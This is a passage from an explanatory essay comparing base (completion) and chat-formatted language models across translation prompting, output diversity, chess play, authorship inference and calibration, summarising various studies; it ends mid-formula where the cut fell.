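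Their simplest prompt was "French:" followed by the French sentence, then "English:" on the next line. They compared it with prompts in OpenAI's original style on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. In a third prompt, they wrote that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The scores are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation.

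| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's style | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's style | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The prompt with bare labels beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt by 5.4 points on Curie but lost to it by 1.6 on Babbage, so the usual summary, that the bare prompt beat ten examples, is true only of Curie. The masterful translator prompt beat the ten-example prompt on both models.

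More surprisingly, adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell saw in the output that GPT-3 was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. With ten examples, Curie's score was almost exactly the same as with none, perhaps because ten unrelated sentences no longer looked like a story.

The failures also support their explanation. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, GPT-3 often added another French sentence or printed a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. A better prompt could therefore raise the average just by getting the model to attempt the task.

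The comparison calls for caution because it covers one task and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't fully reproduce OpenAI's results. With one example, they got a score of 24.1, while OpenAI had published 31.4 for the model they took to be Curie, so their ten-example score may be too low as well. OpenAI also published a score of 38.3 for 64 examples, higher than anything in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test because of API limits, but the score suggests that a large number of examples may do more than identify the task.

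Even so, two short labels raised Curie's score by 14.6 points over OpenAI's prompt with no examples. The model was the same, so the gain came from the prompt's wording and layout. Anyone who had tried only the original prompt would have badly underestimated how well Curie could handle French, and tests of chat models carry the same risk.

### Branching and selecting

Early users also chose among continuations. Gwern estimated that he had to read 50 to 100 poems from the largest GPT-2 model to find one worth showing, but only about five from GPT-3 with a good prompt.

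Selection can help even more if the user chooses after each passage. Suppose that one continuation in five is good and that a story needs four good passages in a row. A single run succeeds about once in 625 attempts. If the user instead generates five continuations for each passage and keeps the best, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and the chance of a good story is about 20%. These figures assume that the continuations are independent. The improvement comes entirely from the user's choices, and someone who sees only the finished story can't tell how many choices the user made.

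The two researchers who ran the translation test built a writing program called Loom around this idea. It stores the text as a tree, so the writer can go back to any point, generate several continuations, follow one and return later to the others. A writer may discover a plot or a voice in a branch they would otherwise never have seen.

A chat product can offer part of this by letting users regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message, but the conversation usually branches only between messages. Loom can also branch in the middle of a sentence, which a chat developer would need prefill to do.

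The API could also select a completion automatically, by generating several and returning the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Gwern found this useful for questions with one right answer. For poetry, it made repetition and recitation more likely, so human taste still had a role in selection. When he asked for new variations on Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", he got chunks of the original under every setting he tried.

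### Did the interface cause the discoveries?

People may have found so many uses for GPT-3 because they could write anything they liked, but the history also fits several other explanations.

The most obvious problem is selection, because people shared their successes and nobody kept a comparable record of dull sessions with a completion interface. In July 2020 one Twitter user posted startling answers from GPT-3, then admitted picking the most sensational ones and said the model gave the opposite answers just as often. A reader of Robertson's post expected the most popular demonstrations to be the ones where the human's work was hardest to see.

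GPT-3 was also new. If step-by-step arithmetic works only in very large models, hardly anyone could have found it before 2020 through any interface. Since each use can be discovered only once, we should expect a burst of discoveries after the release of a much stronger model and fewer later, even if the interface never changes.

The early API users were unusual. OpenAI had approved them, many could program, and some, like Gwern, had already spent a year experimenting with GPT-2, so they might have found interesting uses for GPT-3 through a chat window too. Users' backgrounds explain less in the case of AI Dungeon, whose players needed no approval and included anonymous gamers with no obvious research interest. Their discovery depended partly on a gap in OpenAI's access rules, which let them reach GPT-3 through the game and ask it about mathematics. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon,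 tried to close this gap by having GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom opening. It added its much-disputed content filter only in 2021.

AI Dungeon wasn't a plain completion interface either. Gwern warned people not to treat its Dragon model as GPT-3, because Latitude had trained it further on text adventures, blocked some tokens and sent it only about the last thousand tokens of the story. The game also took turns with the player, as a chat assistant does. So the most famous discovery of the completion era came from a conversation with a character played by a model with extra training.

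The extra layer could interfere with GPT-3's answers. One player who offered characters $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses mostly got narration that a character had written the correct answer on a blackboard. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that had failed in AI Dungeon, it got half of them right. Some combination of Latitude's training, its settings and the fictional frame affected what the player and the two critics saw, but we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

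The reports from 2020 don't test how the interface affected what people discovered. A proper test would give similar people the same new model through either a completion or a chat interface and count the uses each group found. Instruction-trained models now make it easier to judge which uses need raw text.

| Use or technique | Would a plain request to an instruction-trained model do? |
|---|---|
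| Step-by-step arithmetic | Yes. "Let's think step by step" produced large gains. |
| Web-page code and interface layouts | Yes. The description is already a request, and a message can include examples. |
| Conversations with historical figures | Yes, if the model will play the part. |
| Answers with a source address | Yes, though the address may still be wrong. |
| Translation with bare labels | Yes. The labels mainly solved a problem that instruction training also addresses. |
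| Style parody | Usually, but the user loses the option of writing the opening lines. |
| Inserting a phrase into the model's reasoning | No. The developer needs to control the model's own text. |
| Branching in the middle of a sentence | No, unless the provider allows prefill. |

Most of the celebrated uses are in the upper part of the table. In 2020 they often required carefully written documents because GPT-3 was a base model, but later training removed much of that need. The chat format more directly restricts the uses in the last few rows, which are mainly ways of working with a model. Their value depends on what people would have made with them, which is hard to estimate from a list of things people had already made.

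The table also doesn't show whether chat users would have thought of these requests. Gwern notes that several groups rediscovered step-by-step prompting after 2020, so its discovery didn't depend on Holo or AI Dungeon. But the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers also used models that continued raw text, so they don't show how soon someone with only a chat window would have found the technique.

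## Does the chat format make a model's output less varied?

Many early users of GPT-3 generated several continuations and kept the most interesting one, which works only if the continuations differ. Chat assistants often give similar answers to the same prompt, a tendency called diversity collapse. For example, a river appeared in four out of five metaphors about time. Experiments on open models show that the chat template causes some of this collapse, but post-training also reduces variety even without a template. None of this evidence is about usage rules.

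### The same model with and without a template

Yun and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format alone. They gave five chat-trained models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, the same instructions with and without each model's usual chat template.

The study used nine tasks. Three asked for commonsense answers, such as how muscles grow, and three asked for the rest of a story. For each of these six, the researchers used 512 prompts and generated ten responses to each prompt. The other three asked for a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation, and the researchers generated 1,024 responses for each.

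For the first six tasks, a separate program turned each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The diversity score for a prompt is the average distance between its responses:

D = average over all pairs i < j of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

Here e_i is the vector for response i. Identical responses score 0, and responses with nothing in common score about 1.

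For the other three tasks, GPT-4o reduced each response to one label, such as a topic or a title. If P(e) is the share of responses with label e, and m is the number of different labels, the score is

D_topic = −Σ P(e) log P(e) / log m.

Suppose the news items cover four topics. If each topic gets 25% of the items, the score is 1. If science gets 97% and the other topics get 1% each, the top of the fraction is 0.168 and the bottom is 1.386, so the score is 0.12.

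The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Task | With template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Stories from writing prompts | 0.328 | 0.420 |
| Llama-3-8B | Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.192 | 0.385 |
| Mistral-7B | Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.211 | 0.467 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Stories from writing prompts | 0.524 | 0.616 |
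| Llama-3-8B | Book recommendations | 1.488 | 4.025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Book recommendations | 4.297 | 4.095 |

Three of the four exceptions occurred with the label score: Qwen on books and news, and Tulu on travel. The fourth was Llama-3-8B when the task was to write a sentence containing certain words.

The published table also contains label scores above 4, although the formula can't give a value above 1. Yun and colleagues probably left out the division by log m. If so, and if they used natural logarithms, Llama's book recommendations went from the equivalent of about four equally common titles to about 56. The news scores are still hard to understand. Llama's score of 0.14 with the bare instruction suggests that nearly all its news items had the same topic, but the paper opens with an example in which bare instructions produced a broad mix of sport, health and politics. The story results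 are more convincing.

Yun and colleagues also removed the template in stages, using three models and three tasks. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only modestly. Using only the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it somewhat more, but the output was still much less varied than with the bare instruction. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on the special markers.

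The template affected responses most near the start, where it made the model's choice of the next token more predictable. Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the template, but less with it. Asking the model to be creative had mixed results. In a test with a smaller Llama model, the request raised the score on writing prompts from 0.329 to 0.343, compared with 0.477 for the bare instruction. It made travel recommendations more varied than they were with the bare instruction, but it made book recommendations less varied.

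### Is the extra variety any good?

Without a template, a chat-trained model may extend the instruction or wander off the subject instead of answering, and the distance score counts this as variety. To check quality, Yun and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions and had a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, choose the best. Answers written with the template consistently beat those written without it, regardless of how many the reward model could choose from. Removing the template also lowered accuracy on some tasks, including the GSM8K word problems, where it fell from 39% to 24%.

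The researchers had trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in these quality tests themselves, so they could test whether the markers used in training mattered. They trained one version with a chat template and another on the same examples without role markers. On writing prompts, the version trained without markers scored 0.526 for variety. The version trained with markers scored 0.425 when prompted with its template and 0.551 without it. The markers therefore seem to account for most of the loss of variety on this task.

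The result was different for short stories, where the marker-free version scored 0.398. That is closer to the other version's score with its template (0.365) than without it (0.474). The bare instruction also produced less variety than the template in travel and book recommendations, reversing the main result for most of the five models. The template's effect on variety is therefore fairly consistent for stories but less so for recommendations.

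### Time metaphors without the template

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested whether the chat template was the reason models so often compared time to a river. They asked each of fourteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times with the template and fifty times without it. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those without it also used mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

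The template must account for some of the river's dominance, because the models and the request were the same. But it's hard to say how much, since Kwon and Zou plot the result without giving a diversity score. The plot also shows only the two directions in which the responses varied most, and off-topic text could have spread the points out.

In the main experiment, sixteen models received vague openings such as "Actually," without a chat template. They wrote fiction, exam questions, computer programs and much else, whereas with a template they often just asked what the user wanted. Output without a template still differed between model families. More than half the output of OpenAI's gpt-oss models was programming or mathematics, while Llama's most common category was literature, at 9%.

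About 7% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Some of the repeated phrases were polite remarks typical of the end of an assistant's reply, such as "let me know", so removing the template doesn't turn a chat model back into a base model. But it does reveal behavior that users of the ordinary chat interface would be unlikely to see.

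### Separating the effect of training

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested base and chat-trained versions of five open models on story writing. They used 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and generated 50 stories per prompt in each of three conditions:

- a base model with a completion prompt
- its chat-trained version with the same completion prompt
- the chat-trained version with a chat prompt.

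Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of format. The second comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the chat prompt also replaced "The story is as follows" with "Write a story". The study didn't test a base model with a chat template.

Base models often drift away from the task, so every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, with a different story for each of the 50 attempts. These different openings make any similarity between the results more striking.

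One of their measures was the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different stories. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all N stories, in which every story has a similarity of 1 to itself. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/N, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

Fifty identical stories score 1, and fifty stories with nothing in common score 50. A set with 25 copies each of two completely different stories scores 2.

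Training lowered variety in all five models, even with the completion prompt. The chat prompt usually lowered it further, and the extra drop was statistically significant in every comparison except a measure of repeated wording in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also compared the output with human stories. After training, more of the models' stories resembled something a person had written, but they covered less of the range of human stories. By this measure, training improved the quality of individual stories, whereas the chat prompt lowered the quality scores as well as the variety. Those lower scores conflict with Yun and colleagues' test, in which a reward model scored templated answers higher, perhaps because resemblance to human stories and a reward model's score measure different things.

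The researchers could test two of the models, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OLMo 2, after each stage of training. Training on example answers reduced variety. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that raters preferred, reduced it much more. A final stage that rewarded correct answers had little further effect.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four chat-trained versions, using models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

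In the first test, each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The chat-trained models strongly favoured 7, a number that people also tend to choose. The base models were much closer to an even spread, though 7 was their most common answer too, so the bias may have started in pretraining. Raising the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter chat models didn't fix the bias, and much of the extra randomness produced text that wasn't a valid answer.

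When the models produced ten numbers in a row, the numbers were more evenly distributed overall, but the chat-trained models avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from this range has about three repeats on average, and only about one in 650 has none. Every chat-trained model most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base models most often produced sequences with three, as a true random generator would.

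The games measured how much being predictable hurt a model's results. The opponent could see the model's probabilities for each possible next move and choose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched one of them. The scores below are the larger models' win percentage minus their loss percentage.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
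|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, final version | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The comparison with the base model can't separate the effects of training and format, because West and Potts used chat templates only for the chat-trained models. They also gave Llama-Instruct a system message saying that it was an expert at following instructions, which may not be the best way to get unpredictable output. But the three Tulu versions used the same template, so the 36-point drop in hide-and-seek between the first and second comes from training. This agrees with the OLMo results about DPO.

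In a small poetry test, base, Tulu and Llama-Instruct models each wrote five four-line poems on four subjects, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, the preferred poem on only one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with "Softly", and four began with "Softly darkness". The base model's poems began in five different ways, including "Sleep is a temporary death." Yet one of the "Softly" poems won the contest for preference, and another won for pleasantness.

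### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) tested whether this loss of variety carries over to what people write with a model's help. Padmakumar and He had 38 experienced writers write 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the instruction-trained text-davinci-003.

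With both models, the writer pressed a key and the program offered five continuations of the draft, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Because neither model had a chat interface, the experiment provides evidence about the effects of training, even though the base models differed.

Writers used the two models in much the same way. They accepted about 70% of suggestions from each, and roughly a third of the finished text came from the model. To compare the arguments, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how similar each list was to the others on the same topic.

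| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that were unique, at one threshold | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 were significantly more similar than the others, while davinci had no significant effect. The difference came from the model's contributions, not from the parts people wrote. The effect was modest, with similarity rising by about 8%, but the writers could reject any suggestion they found dull. People who ask a chatbot for a whole essay have less chance to add their own ideas, so the effect on their essays may be larger.

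### Why do the answers converge?

One explanation for the loss of variety is that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and argue that it plays a central role.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose that several answers are equally good, and that answer y has probability p(y) before preference training. Raters give it a bonus of α log p(y), so more typical answers get higher ratings. Training usually also includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to

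p(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect here as lowering the temperature to 0.5. In the earlier "Time is a" example, "river" would become more likely and "loom" less likely, even though raters considered them equally good apart from familiarity.

The "Softly" poems illustrate a related problem. A rater who compares poems one pair at a time has no reason to object to a pleasant opening. The repetition is visible only to someone who reads many poems by the same model, so ordinary ratings don't penalise it.

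Training on example answers also reduces variety, so ratings can't be the only cause. Outsiders found it hard to identify the cause. In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* with the company Conjecture. The post described how text-davinci-002 often concentrated far more probability on a few continuations than davinci did, even when many were reasonable. In the original title, janus mistakenly attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on predicted human ratings.

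Janus later published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data but fine-tuned the model on highly rated examples instead. The observations were still valid, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-002 had lost more variety than an RLHF model.

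This seems to conflict with the OLMo results, where preference training reduced variety the most. But text-davinci-002 was trained on highly rated examples, so the raters' taste could have affected the model without any reinforcement learning. These were also completion models, so the collapse happened without a chat template.

The chat template may reduce variety because its markers have become a cue for the assistant's usual style. This would explain why responses open more predictably with the markers and vary more without them. It would also explain why switching at random between several chat templates barely increased variety, since all of them introduce an assistant's reply.

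Janus had offered a broader account in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. It argued that a base model is best understood as a simulator, which can continue a text as any of the many people or characters who might have written it. The prompt affects which character appears, but the model isn't any one of them. On this view, post-training makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the rest.

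The simulator view helps explain why a watchmaker's notebook and a country song lead to different metaphors, while a plain request leads to the assistant's usual one. Typicality bias explains why the assistant uses river metaphors so often, which the simulator view does not, since a single character could be inventive. The two explanations are compatible, and no experiment so far has measured how much each contributes.

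### Recovering variety in chat

A chat user can get more variety by asking for several answers and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that this technique, called verbalized sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. It requires no further training or access to the temperature setting. The result also suggests that some of the variety that seems lost in post-training is still in the model.

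The probabilities may not contribute much to the variety, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once, on questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 92% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. The questions were simple, so the results don't rule out a larger benefit for jokes or stories.

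Asking for a list probably works because the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, as the chat-trained models did with sequences of numbers. This works well for brainstorming but is less suitable for simulating a random process or a survey of the public, where repeated answers are part of the result. It also doesn't help when many users each ask for a single metaphor and all get one about a river.

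People who run open models have another option. Peeperkorn and colleagues combined the probabilities from a chat model with those from its base model:

score(t) = γ log p_chat(t) + (1 − γ) log p_base(t).

They set γ to 0.5 and considered only tokens to which the chat model gave a reasonably high probability. If the chat model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 50% each, the combined probabilities are 75% and 25%. Combining the models this way made stories more varied for four of the five models without lowering their quality. Customers of commercial chat services can't use this method because they have no access to the base model.

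Developers can also change the training. *PRISM* (2026) describes recent methods that reward rare results or add a bonus for diversity. These methods have drawn interest partly because variety also matters for problems with a right answer. If a model keeps trying the same approach to a difficult problem, running it a hundred times won't help much.

### Variety, novelty and usefulness

Diversity scores measure how much a model's outputs differ from each other, not whether the ideas are new to the world, so a model could score very well with a hundred different clichés. For example, adding "Time is a currency" to a set of metaphors about rivers makes the set more varied, even though people have been saying that time is money for centuries.

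More variety can also mean more bad results. In the poetry contests, the base model's poems won every prize for originality, but their median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15. Someone who wants one reliable answer to a practical question may be better off with the chat model.

Variety is most useful when people can easily generate many outputs and recognise a good one. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs would show a user something new and valuable. If the outputs are independent, the user has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of these in 50 attempts. If post-training and the chat template reduced the rate to 0.1%, the chance would fall to 5%, and the user would need about 1,000 attempts to get back to 64%.

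## Which abilities show better in completion form, and which in chat form?

Chess is a clearer test than creative writing because a chess program can score every move, whereas people disagree about which metaphor is best. The best-known case of a completion model outperforming related chat models comes from chess. Researchers have made similar comparisons for other abilities, such as recognising an author or judging how likely an answer is to be right. In most of these comparisons, the models differed in training as well as format.

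### Chess in 2023

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-trained model for its completion interface. Slatton (2023) reported the same day that the model played chess at about 1800 Elo.

An Elo rating predicts how players will do against each other. If a player rated R meets an opponent rated R_opp, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

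E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400)).

A player rated 1800 should score 64% against someone rated 1700 and 24% against someone rated 2000. This fits Slatton's results, in which the model beat a version of the chess program Stockfish rated about 1700 and lost to one rated about 2000.

Slatton had earlier built a chess player from the chat model GPT-4, using descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but the player lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Slatton gave the newer model little more than a list of moves, so the two attempts differed in the model, the training and the prompt. Slatton's thread also quotes a larger test of the newer model, with 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, in which 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

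The prompt in *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) imitated the start of a published game record. It named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave their ratings and the moves so far. The model continued the record, and Carlini's program played the next move from that continuation.

The model was predicting a document, which isn't quite the same as trying to win. Carlini gave it the start of a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model copied this terrible move, probably because opponents usually reply with the same joke. In another test, Carlini kept the same board position but replaced the moves leading to it with bizarre, legal ones. The model then solved only about half as many puzzles. It may have predicted the play of weaker players or lost track of the pieces.

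### Format, instruction training or more chess games?

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested thirteen models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Dynomight offered four possible explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction training destroys the ability.
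- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess.

Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had gone through it too. Base and chat models from other companies differed much less than OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's training data mattered.

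Other evidence supports the data explanation. According to the forum post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, about 4% of the documents that OpenAI's base model davinci-002 generated from an empty prompt were chess games. Chess probably made up a smaller share of the training text, because game records are short. OpenAI has also said that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher.

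The first test wasn't entirely fair to the base models. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) explains that every model got the same instruction to act as a grandmaster and choose a move. A reader of dynomight's post objected that a base model would normally get an unfinished game to continue. Dynomight also forced the open models to choose legal moves, but gave OpenAI's models up to ten tries before the program picked a legal move at random.

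Dynomight's second round of tests focused on chat models. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that the two changes that helped GPT-4o most were including three examples of positions and good replies, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. With careful prompting, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

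Repeating the game probably helped because it put a game record just before the new move, so the model was doing something close to completion inside its chat reply. This shows that chat training hadn't removed the ability. Dynomight concluded that OpenAI's models were trained on more or better chess games than other models, and that the chat form made the ability harder to elicit.

A separate experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, tested the layout more directly. Researchers put the game so far either in a single message or in alternating user and assistant messages, one move at a time. Among prompts that nearly always produced a chess move, the illegal-move rate ranged from roughly 5% to a little over 25%, compared with 0.25% or less for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Over 40 turns, a player with a 5% chance of an illegal move on each turn has a 13% chance of making none, while a player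 with a 0.25% chance per turn has a 90% chance.

When the best chat prompts produced legal moves, the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish their quality from that of the completion model's moves. Even after fine-tuning on good moves, the model that learned from games in a single block made fewer illegal moves than the one that learned from alternating messages. More training examples might have closed this gap, but the experiment shows that format can affect performance even when the starting model and the moves it learns from are the same.

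### Chess in 2026

By 2025 some chat models could reason at length before answering. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had models play chess against an opponent that moved at random. The models played through a conversation in which they could get the current board, get a list of legal moves or make a move. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and other models won 0.7%.

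Many of the other models failed to follow the procedure. Such errors ended 72% of their games, compared with 24% for reasoning models. GPT-4o followed the procedure without errors but drew 90% of its games against random moves, and most of its games ran almost to the move limit. The prompts help explain why these results differ from dynomight's. Dynomight gave GPT-4o the full game so far and had the model repeat it, whereas Kolasani and colleagues withheld the game history. The opponents and possibly the versions of GPT-4o also differed, but a tester who had used only the setup without the game history would have concluded that GPT-4o could barely play.

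The best model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached only 758 Elo. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rating of 1511 on the same leaderboard, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The digest also covers a leaderboard that rates continuation and reasoning separately, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in continuation with 1810 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in reasoning with 1869.

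These ratings come from different groups of opponents, so a rating of 1800 on one leaderboard may not indicate the same skill as 1800 on another. *Game Arena* (2026) rates ten language models only on games against each other, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 1325 while Grok 4 reached 773. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of thirteen models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random.

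*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports the strongest recent result. Its chess-trained model, Queen, reached 2697 on a scale anchored to ratings from the website Lichess, more than 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 above Google's Gemini, both general models. Each model played only 32 games, so these estimates are rough. Queen started at 1782 and improved through seven rounds of training on the results of chess searches, so its rating is better evidence about specialised training than about format.

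Completion therefore no longer has a clear advantage in chess. The strongest chat models now play at least roughly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, but by a different method. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which puts the older model nearer 1700, notes that the model predicted each move directly without reasoning in words. Chat models still struggle with chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports that no frontier model solved as much as 40% of its original set in December 2025, while the two best human players in a small comparison each solved 75% of theirs.

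### Inferring who wrote a text

Some users of the GPT-4 base model noticed that it seemed to recognise them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried using it as a writing assistant by setting up a simulated conversation about his draft. The assistant character repeatedly insisted that Drexler had written the text. A fairly well-known Haskell programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds of continuation, it generated a link to a repository for her draft posts, with her name in it.

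These stories are second-hand, and we don't know how often the model named the wrong person. Drexler has published a lot on unusual subjects, so the model may have identified him from the topic alone. Nobody reported giving the same drafts to the chat version of GPT-4, so we can't conclude from these stories that post-training removed the ability.

The ability to identify a text's author may show up in a completion interface because texts often include a byline or a link to the author's website, and a base model will sometimes predict one without being asked who wrote the text. A chat model usually has to be asked, and its developer may have trained it not to guess.

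Controlled work has tested a more limited version of the task. In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models in Authorship Attribution* (2024), Hu, Zheng and Huang measured how well an author's earlier writing helped a model predict a new passage. If s_a is a sample by author a, and every candidate is equally likely at the start, the probability that a wrote text t is

P(a | t) = P(t | s_a) / Σ_b P(t | s_b).

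Small differences add up over a passage. Suppose Ann and Ben are the two candidates, and each word of a 100-word passage is on average 2% more probable after Ann's sample than after Ben's. The whole passage is then about seven times as probable after Ann's sample, which gives her an 88% chance of being the author.

Given one writing sample from each of ten authors, this method picked the right author about 85% of the time with Llama-3-70B. It also did better than asking models to name the author. The method requires the probability of text that the user supplies, which chat interfaces generally don't return, so a user with only a chat window couldn't try it.

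Chat models can still infer a lot about who wrote a text. Staab and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked about attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. They found up to 68% of the correct matches, with 90% of their guesses correct. Their systems relied mainly on what people had written about themselves, so the result is weaker evidence that models can recognise someone's style.

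These studies don't settle whether base models are better than their chat versions at naming the author of a text. Researchers could test this directly by giving both versions of a model unpublished drafts by well-known and obscure people, then counting the right and wrong names.

### Judging how likely an answer is to be right

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability, about 80% should be correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the N answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

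ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. If half a model's answers have 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.05.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI measured how closely the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on a multiple-choice exam matched how often those answers were correct. The base model had a calibration error of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI attributed the increase to post-training, but it published too little about the prompts to rule out an effect of format.

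Preference training could make a model more confident, without teaching it anything about the question, by exaggerating its existing leanings. It reduces variety in the same way. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, which suggests that much of the information about uncertainty was still in the model.

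Chat users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, and found that the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often cutting calibration error by about half. So the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured doesn't necessarily affect chat users who ask for a percentage.

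In newer results, base models are still better calibrated when confidence is measured by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model the same question many times and grouped answers that meant the same thing. If 70 out of 100 answers named the same city, the model's confidence in that city was 70%. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on question answering. Instruction training with reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering each made calibration worse.

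A different reward can repair some of the damage. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after reasoning and gave it a reward of

c − (q − c)²,

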